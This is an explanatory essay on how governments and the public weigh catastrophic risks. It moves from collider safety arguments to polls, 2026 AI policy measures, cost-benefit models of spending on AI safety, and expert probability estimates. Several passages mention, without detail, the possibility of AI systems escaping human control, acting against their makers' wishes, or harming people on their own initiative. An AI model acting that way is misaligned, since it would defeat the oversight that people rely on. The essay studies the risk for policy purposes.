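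CERN's argument about strangelets had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far more than the limit of 2 in a billion a year that the argument was supposed to establish. For the same reason, very small probability estimates deserve little trust, and no human argument is reliable enough to support the most extreme ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes one such estimate, from a physicist who spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's later and larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth.

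In 2005, after the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, the inhabitants of the surviving ones would see much the same quiet past as we do. This also weakens any inference from history that human extinction is unlikely. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect, their new limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the old one.

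That outcome shows the weakness in Ord and colleagues' calculation. They have some evidence on how often arguments are flawed, but they admit that they are guessing the chance of disaster if this one is flawed. A mistake in a safety report may have no effect on the danger. If the reader puts the chance of disaster given a flawed report at 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total hardly differs from the report's figure. The formula gives a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but it doesn't provide a better one.

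Allowing for error also matters much less when the estimate is not tiny. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 10% into 10.001%, and that a flawed argument for a high probability may just as easily have overstated it as understated it. This is relevant to AI because, according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

Some readers worried that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. Strangelets were different because physicists could describe, step by step, how they might destroy the Earth.

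Additional independent arguments can reduce the doubt. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Any that the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have created harmful ones. If both claims were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a billion. But the arguments share some physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

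### Explaining before or after the decision

Critics improved the collider studies a good deal. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring remarks about the limits. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) records that the panel also conceded that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all the limits. The panel then based its case on theory.

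But the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the first version. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report. Running the machine was probably safe, but the laboratory gave the public a bad argument for its safety and did not publicise the correction.

Kent wants governments to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone builds such a machine, and to bring in experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggest two teams, one to estimate the risk and another to try to prove the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism between them. Either plan would come closer than a report from a panel chosen by the laboratory to the kind of accountability that improves judgment.

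Such a review takes time, but the delay need not cost much. On Posner's figures, postponing the collider's ten years of benefits by one year would have cost about $60 million. When a harm has never happened, a year's wait adds almost nothing to the record, so waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to look for mistakes.

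## Is concern about AI catastrophe a panic, a neglected danger or both?

An official who overestimates the risk of explosions can check accident records to see which way to adjust. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, meaning harm from advanced AI on the scale of millions of deaths or more, so a reformer first has to work out whether people worry about it too much or too little. They may well do both. News coverage and party loyalty seem to affect how worried people say they are, but very few voters treat the danger as a priority.

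### What each diagnosis predicts

If concern about AI is an availability cascade, most of the people who are worried will have picked up the concern from others, and some will privately doubt what they say in public. Concern will also rise whenever the news covers AI danger, even if nobody has learned anything new. If AI catastrophe is a neglected danger, spending and attention will be low relative to well-informed people's estimates of the risk.

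Concern about AI catastrophe can be both a panic and a neglected danger, because beliefs that spread through a cascade are sometimes true. In the waste dump example, four cascades in five end with the right answer. People can also pick up a worry from their neighbours and do nothing about it.

The prediction about news coverage is hard to test because real discoveries make news too. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into power stations' computers, and the newspapers report it. Concern will rise the following week whether people are copying each other or responding sensibly to the discovery.

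### What the polls asked

In September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The total of 73% may overstate how frightened people are, because it is easy to agree that something "could potentially" happen. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% might reasonably be very concerned. In an earlier YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned about a technology actually causing the end of the human race, and 45% were not. That question was not specifically about AI, which may also have lowered the figure.

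*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. People may want AI to slow down for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, so the poll does not measure that fear. Early in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Its survey also found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area.

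The magazine The Argument came closest to asking about probability. In its poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |
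| YouGov, earlier survey | A technology causing the end of the human race | 41% concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI | 27% think it likely |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% say too fast |
| Pew Research Center (2026), June 2026 | More use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that the wording changed the numbers a good deal. In every survey, though, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

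Concern alone does not show bias. To show that people overestimate a risk, a pollster has to ask how likely they think it is and compare their answers with a better estimate. The 73% may not be wrong about anything, but the 27% who think extinction is likely are probably too pessimistic, since most experts who have given a figure put the probability well below 50%.

Most people also don't want the drastic measures one might expect in a panic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% of people wanted AI companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it, although most worried that AI would harm people on its own initiative.

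### Does concern follow the news?

Pew has asked Americans the same question about AI in daily life since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

The jump came soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when millions of people first used a capable chatbot. In the spring of 2023, well-known researchers and company heads also signed open letters about the dangers of AI. People may have been reacting to ChatGPT, the letters or both.

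The flat trend afterwards is hard for both sides to explain. A self-reinforcing cascade should have made more people worried each year. But AI also became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so people who were following the evidence should have changed their minds in one direction or the other. Steadily growing fear also seems inconsistent with Gallup (2026), which found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

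Worry about AI rose around the time of a burst of warnings in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported the rise in the United States, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after a week of such warnings. Yet 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that month that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little different from its March poll. Americans may have judged AI's effect on their daily lives separately from the warnings, which would be sensible because the warnings concerned rogue AI agents and not everyday use.

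*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, gives firmer evidence that coverage itself affects concern. In an experiment with 10,800 people, headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more concerned about catastrophe. The researchers chose at random which headlines each person saw, so new discoveries about AI cannot explain the difference. But people were still more worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe.

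We would learn more if the headlines also gave a probability, with half the readers seeing that forecasters put the chance of catastrophe this century at 0.1% and the other half seeing 10%. If both groups then wanted to spend the same amount on prevention, that would be probability neglect.

A split between political camps is the best sign that people have taken a belief from others. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of progress in AI, so the gap is hard to explain by evidence alone. At least one group has probably taken its view partly from its own side.

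We can't tell from the poll which group that is. Liberals may have picked up a fear from each other, or conservatives may have ignored good reasons to worry. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that President Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, which gave Republicans a reason to play down the danger. The split is far from complete, since 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. AI is now more divisive than genetically modified food, on which Kahan found no cultural divide, but less divisive than climate change, on which the divide is enormous.

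### Are warnings evidence or pressure?

Some of the loudest warnings come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that dangerous hacking abilities had already arrived. He thought that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. He was encouraged that others in the industry had "come around to the same positions" that Anthropic had held for years.

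Other companies may have come to agree because their own tests showed the same abilities. Each new warning would then add evidence, which is valuable because outsiders can't test unreleased models. Or the companies may have kept quiet until agreeing became respectable, in which case their warnings add very little. Commercial motives make this harder to judge. A warning can bring regulation that hurts the company, but it also advertises how powerful its products are and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

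Warnings about AI rest on different kinds of evidence. If someone claims that a model can find security flaws, outsiders can check the flaws it found. A claim that a future model might escape human control is more of a forecast, and the person making it may know little more than other experts do.

Another weakness of open letters is that they don't count the people who refused to sign. Suppose 300 researchers sign a letter, and only one in three of those who agree with it signs. Then about 900 researchers agree, which is 9% of a field of 10,000 but 90% of a field of 1,000. A reader who sees only a long list of famous names can't tell these cases apart, and neither can a researcher deciding whether to sign. An anonymous survey of the whole field is better evidence, for the same reason that Kuran and Sunstein wanted anonymous polls.

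Sunstein wrote in The New Republic that complacency, too, "can be contagious" when people in a group assure one another that nothing can go badly wrong. He also attributed complacency to people's optimism about their own luck and their dislike of thinking about disaster. In AI, a researcher who fears looking like a crank may keep a worry private, as non-smokers once did about second-hand smoke. An employee with valuable shares in an AI company also has a financial reason to stay quiet. The number of people who speak up is therefore a poor measure of how many are worried, and it could be too high or too low.

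### The case for panic

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes precautionary regulation, argued in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) that new information technologies repeatedly set off fears far greater than the evidence supports. Examples include fears about online predators, violent video games and a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Journalists gain readers from such fears, and interest groups gain attention and money. Most people learn to live with the technology, so Thierer preferred education and adaptation to bans.

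This history is a good reason to be suspicious of vivid stories about new machines, but a list of false alarms does not show how often alarms are false. Estimating that would also require counting the warnings that turned out to be right and the dangers that nobody noticed in time, such as lead in petrol. People can also adapt only if they survive the first disaster, and an AI catastrophe, unlike a harmful video game, might not be survivable.

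The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more careful argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They do not call concern about AI a panic, and they agree that people could use AI to do serious harm. Their complaint is that supporters of drastic measures overlook the costs. On their account, a government measure is more "extraordinary" the more it does the following:

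- It restricts people because of harms that someone expects, not harms that have happened.
- It burdens those who make a tool instead of those who misuse it.
- It relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of the normal process of making law.

Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures would buy little time, because rivals can match the best models within months. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict these models too, and perhaps license every release. They recall that the US government once used export controls to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

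This is Sunstein's point about people who have the benefits of a rule "on screen" but not its costs. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies find their security flaws, and require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. These defences would work whichever AI model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

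They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It needs money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company. Governments may therefore overreact and underreact to the same danger, by imposing a dramatic restriction while leaving duller defences unfunded.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience is much less burdensome than restricting AI, but they don't estimate the cost of either. They also admit that a few months' delay could help defenders prepare. Their examples concern people who misuse AI, and better security on hospital computers may do less against a system that acts against its makers' wishes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents, so the essay addresses the more common of the two fears.

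### The case for neglect

Phillips-Robins found no regulatory analysis that valued protection from hostile AI, and thinks psychology only partly explains this. Each country also hopes that others will pay for protection, and voters do not reward politicians for preventing a disaster that might happen in fifty years.

The routine of government makes this worse. Phillips-Robins reports that about a third of agency rules carry out explicit instructions from Congress, and most of the rest update older rules. Agencies are therefore unlikely to consider a danger that no law mentions and no existing rule covers. The proposed remedy is to require relevant agencies to report every year on possible catastrophes in their area, with expert estimates of how likely each one is.

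Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, sets out the economic argument in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). The people with most to lose from extinction have not been born, so they cannot vote or pay for their own protection. An AI company that makes its model more capable earns the profits, but much of the benefit of its safety research goes to rivals and future generations. Leigh therefore expects companies to invest too much in dangerous abilities and too little in defences.

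These are reasons to expect too little spending, but confirming it would require comparing actual spending with an informed estimate of the risk. If the reasons are right, cost-benefit analysis can fix only part of the problem. It may help an official who has never thought about AI catastrophe, but it won't sway a minister who understands the danger and would rather let another country pay to reduce it.

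The strongest evidence of neglect among the public is Jain's poll, in which only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not rank AI as important.

Some people who expect the end of humanity but vote on the price of groceries may think the end is far away, or that no government can stop it. Others may not really believe what they told the pollster, perhaps because they picked up the idea from the news without thinking about it. If so, their answers are evidence of both a cascade and neglect. The frightened voters Kuran and Sunstein describe at Love Canal took officials hostage. A fear as shallow as this one seems unlikely to force a government to do anything like Superfund.

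Governments have stopped ignoring AI since Phillips-Robins wrote, two months before ChatGPT appeared. But paying attention to AI does not mean that they compare the costs and benefits of what they do about it.

### Did analysis come before action in 2026?

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

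Normal cost-benefit review hardly applies to actions like these. The 1993 order on regulatory review covers agency rules that apply generally. An executive order comes from the president, not an agency, a voluntary framework is not a rule, and an instruction to a single company does not apply generally. Officials may have weighed the costs and benefits in private, but outsiders cannot easily check. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

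Of the two US measures, Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare. Forcing a company to withdraw its products is much closer to their idea of an extraordinary measure, so by their standards it needs a stronger justification.

Officials could have done a rough break-even analysis even in June. Suppose that losing the models for 19 days cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million. At $10 million per statistical life, the withdrawal would have had to prevent 50 deaths on average, which it could do by reducing the chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 20,000. Officials could then have explained what they expected to reduce the risk by that much in those 19 days, such as repairs to vulnerable software. If they couldn't, the withdrawal would have been hard to defend, however frightening the models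 were.

The European Union's main change in 2026 went the other way. An amendment to its AI Act took effect in July and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So the EU acted quickly against a vivid harm with identifiable victims and delayed action on less vivid ones. This need not be bias, because society loses very little by banning such apps.

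The amendment is weak evidence about catastrophe, because the Act deals with large-scale dangers mainly in separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of its original proposal could not have covered those rules, because EU lawmakers added them later. With its 2025 proposal for the amendment, the Commission published a staff paper instead of a full impact assessment. That paper concentrated on savings for businesses and public bodies, which are easier to count than the harm that up to sixteen more months without the duties might do to everyone else.

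## What do cost-benefit calculations say about AI catastrophe?

Government agencies have done very few cost-benefit calculations for AI catastrophe, so most come from economists and philosophers, who generally conclude that governments spend far too little on prevention. Their results depend mainly on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk each dollar removes, and nobody has measured either.

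### From a $10 million life to a share of GDP

The best-known calculation is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life that US agencies use, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per person, about $86,000. Jones spreads this amount over ten to twenty years, or roughly 5–10% of income a year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

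Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. But he admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Sunstein's theory is another reason for caution, since it predicts that people overspend on frightening dangers that are in the news every day.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove only part of it. Jones therefore models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety:

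maximise u(c) + (1 − δ) × βV, where c + x = y

Here y is income, x is spending on safety and c is what remains to consume. The satisfaction from consuming it is u(c), V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. The chance that everyone dies at the end of the period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, is δ. It falls as spending rises:

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]

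where z is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP. The other three numbers are assumptions:

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything (1% in the baseline).
- φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove (one half).
- ξ is the fraction of that removable share that a full year's GDP would remove (also one half).

So spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these values, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimal share rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, and falls to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk.

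Because the assumptions are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In 65%, it was at least 1% of GDP, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

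### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones's own starting point suggests that these figures are too high. Under the baseline assumptions, spending a year's GDP, or about $86,000 a person, lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, less than a third of what it costs. Yet optimal spending in the model is more than a year and a half's GDP.

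The reason appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of income, but it counts the cost of ten years of safety spending as if it were one year's. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the formula as making the risk ten times smaller. At a 1% risk, the best amount to spend then falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero, and the risk would have to be 10% to justify spending 15.8%.

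The table applies the formula to three levels of risk. Each cell gives the best share of GDP to spend each year for ten years. The figure in brackets is the best share once the cost of all ten years is counted. Spending is "weak" if a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk and "strong" if it would remove 80%.

| Risk without any spending | Weak spending | Baseline | Strong spending |
|---|---|---|---|
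| 0.01% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| 1% | 7.2% (0%) | 15.8% (0%) | 12.5% (0%) |
| 10% | 52% (7.2%) | 40% (15.8%) | 25% (12.5%) |

More effective spending can raise or lower the recommended budget. If spending achieves too little, it isn't worth doing, but if it achieves a great deal, a smaller sum is enough. This is why, at a 10% risk, Jones's formula gives the largest budget when spending is only weakly effective.

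After the correction, baseline spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year. An enormous budget is therefore still justified if one accepts the researchers' figure and Jones's assumptions about spending. But the claim that at least 1% of GDP is right in most cases no longer holds. None of the main simulations has a risk above 2%, and in most of them the best amount would be zero.

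### Asteroids and other objections

Two economists have criticised the paper on other grounds. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that people value preventing extinction as highly as Jones assumes. Jones treats extinction as exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier tests this assumption against what governments spend on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

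By Chevalier's rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion on tracking and deflecting asteroids, and this halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that one would devastate the country. That lowered the ten-year risk by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, this saves about 4,100 lives on average, so the country paid about $750,000 for each. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, ten times as much.

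One explanation is that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies. Another, which Chevalier also mentions, is that the public finds it hard to judge very small probabilities. If the second is right, low spending on asteroids is an example of the neglect that cost-benefit analysis is supposed to correct, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of what people want. A 2023 survey that Chevalier cites fits this explanation better, because only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. (Approving of a programme in a survey costs nothing, of course.)

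Chevalier's other objection is harder to answer. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But preventing human extinction would protect everyone, so each government has the reason to wait for others that Phillips-Robins described. If the United States slowed its AI companies, other countries might even speed theirs up. A calculation for one country doesn't solve this problem, even if every number in it is right.

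In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari asks what the money would buy. The costs of pandemic precautions and the deaths they were meant to prevent were fairly clear, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Many proposals would also slow AI down, so their cost includes lost benefits, which Jones's model leaves out. For comparison, Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP and US spending on limiting climate change at 0.6–1.2%.

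Some AI safety spending might even do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, points out that people who work on AI safety often accuse one another of making the danger worse. In Jones's formula, more spending never raises the risk.

### A smaller budget for several dangers

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about underspending with a much smaller budget. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider what the US government should spend on AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they calculate as follows:

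1. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Combined, these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade.
2. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. That makes an American's risk about 1% over the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
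3. A package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. This lowers each American's risk by 0.055 points and so saves an average of 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
5. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

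The package passes the cost-benefit test with the cautious values Shulman and Thornley chose for lives and discounting. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley give future generations no weight, because giving them weight could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

The result depends on step 3, the estimate of how much the package lowers the chance of catastrophe. Given that estimate, the 1.85% hardly matters, except as a limit on how much risk the package could remove. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but doesn't provide evidence for it. If the package lowered the chance by only 0.05 percentage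 points, the benefit would be $323 billion, less than the cost. If it lowered the chance by 0.5 points, which they think is more likely, the benefit would be about eight times the cost.

The result also provides little evidence about AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the budget. Most of the rest is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley think that part would pay for itself just by preventing another Covid-19. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing. But with the same cautious values, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

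Shulman and Thornley disagree with Jones far more about the effect of spending than about the size of the danger. On Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $10 trillion, or a third of a year's GDP. Shulman and Thornley's package would do it for $400 billion, a twenty-fifth as much. Part of the difference may be that their package also covers pandemics, where governments know more about what to buy. The first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem may also achieve much more than later ones, whereas in Jones's formula they achieve only slightly more.

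### What would slower AI cost?

Governments that delay or give up advanced AI to reduce the risk also lose its benefits. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for those benefits. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They compare a world without such AI, where the economy grows by 1.75% a year, with one where it grows by as much as 30% a year if all goes well.

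The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called θ. If θ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of satisfaction, so decades of rapid growth are worth a great deal. If θ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, and growth can never add enough to make up for a large risk of losing everything. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner find that the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is

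- 45% if θ is 1,
- 0.28% if θ is 1.5, the value they prefer, and
- about 0.001% if θ is 2.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their results are extremely sensitive to θ. Two analysts who both put the risk at 5% would give opposite advice if one set θ at 1 and the other at 1.5. Estimates of θ mostly come from studying how people save and take risks with money, and Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether the same number describes attitudes to extinction.

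They also calculate what people would pay to make AI safe. Even with θ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This figure is less absurd if growth reaches 30%, because consumption would then rise eightfold in about seven years and make up the loss.

Their main calculation leaves out the possibility that AI could also save lives. In earlier work, summarised in his slides from August 2025, Jones found that people with a high θ would accept a risk of at most 2% in return for 10% growth. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, they would accept about 25%, since a risk of dying from AI may be worth taking for someone who would otherwise die of cancer.

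Forecasts now give some idea of the lives at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Experts also forecast that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

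Suppose that a one-year delay causes 1.15 million deaths, the difference between the two forecasts for 2050. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill at least 800 million people. The delay would then prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, or 1 in 700. This estimate is crude because it counts only three diseases and a single year, but it does show that a fairly small reduction in the risk could justify a delay despite the deaths it would cause.

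### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts have no past cases to count, so they take the probability of AI catastrophe from surveys and forecasting projects. The figure they quote most often comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

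The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the calculated expected loss.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates that a panel of experts gave in May and June 2026 for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning that AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 5% and 10%.

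The widest gap between groups appears in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

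| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% median, 16.2% mean |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% median |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% median |
| Worried experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
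| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% median |

The estimates vary partly because of who answers. The Harvard audience had come to a talk about AI's dangers, and people who already fear AI are more likely to attend one. The estimates also depend on how the outcome is defined. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk received more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 a chance of 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

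Experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. So superforecasters also expect AI to do serious harm, but they disagree more with experts about whether such harm could grow until it threatened everyone.

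Well-known individuals disagree even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said 10–20% but added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

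### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They wrote that a probability can be based on past cases of the same kind (an insurer counts accidents), a well-tested theory (an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path), or personal judgment. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are based only on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgment as a number makes speculation look like knowledge.

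They were not reassured by superforecasters' records, because good forecasts of elections and wars don't show that someone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Under the usual scoring method, if an event doesn't happen, the forecaster's penalty is the square of the probability they gave. Someone who said 1% loses 0.0001 points, and someone who said 0.1% loses 0.000001, so a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger tenfold while barely affecting their score.

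Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates are too high, partly because worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. Even so, they preferred policies that make sense whether the true risk is high or low.

One possible answer, from Shulman and Thornley, is that the estimates don't have to be accurate if the risk only needs to exceed some low value. They also point to other evidence, such as near-misses with nuclear weapons and the speed of progress in AI. The strength of this answer depends on the price of the policy. It works well for $10 billion of safety research, which would pay for itself with a tiny reduction in risk, but not for Jones's budget. The risk has to exceed 2.4% to justify that budget, with all ten years counted and spending at its baseline, and informed people disagree about whether it does.

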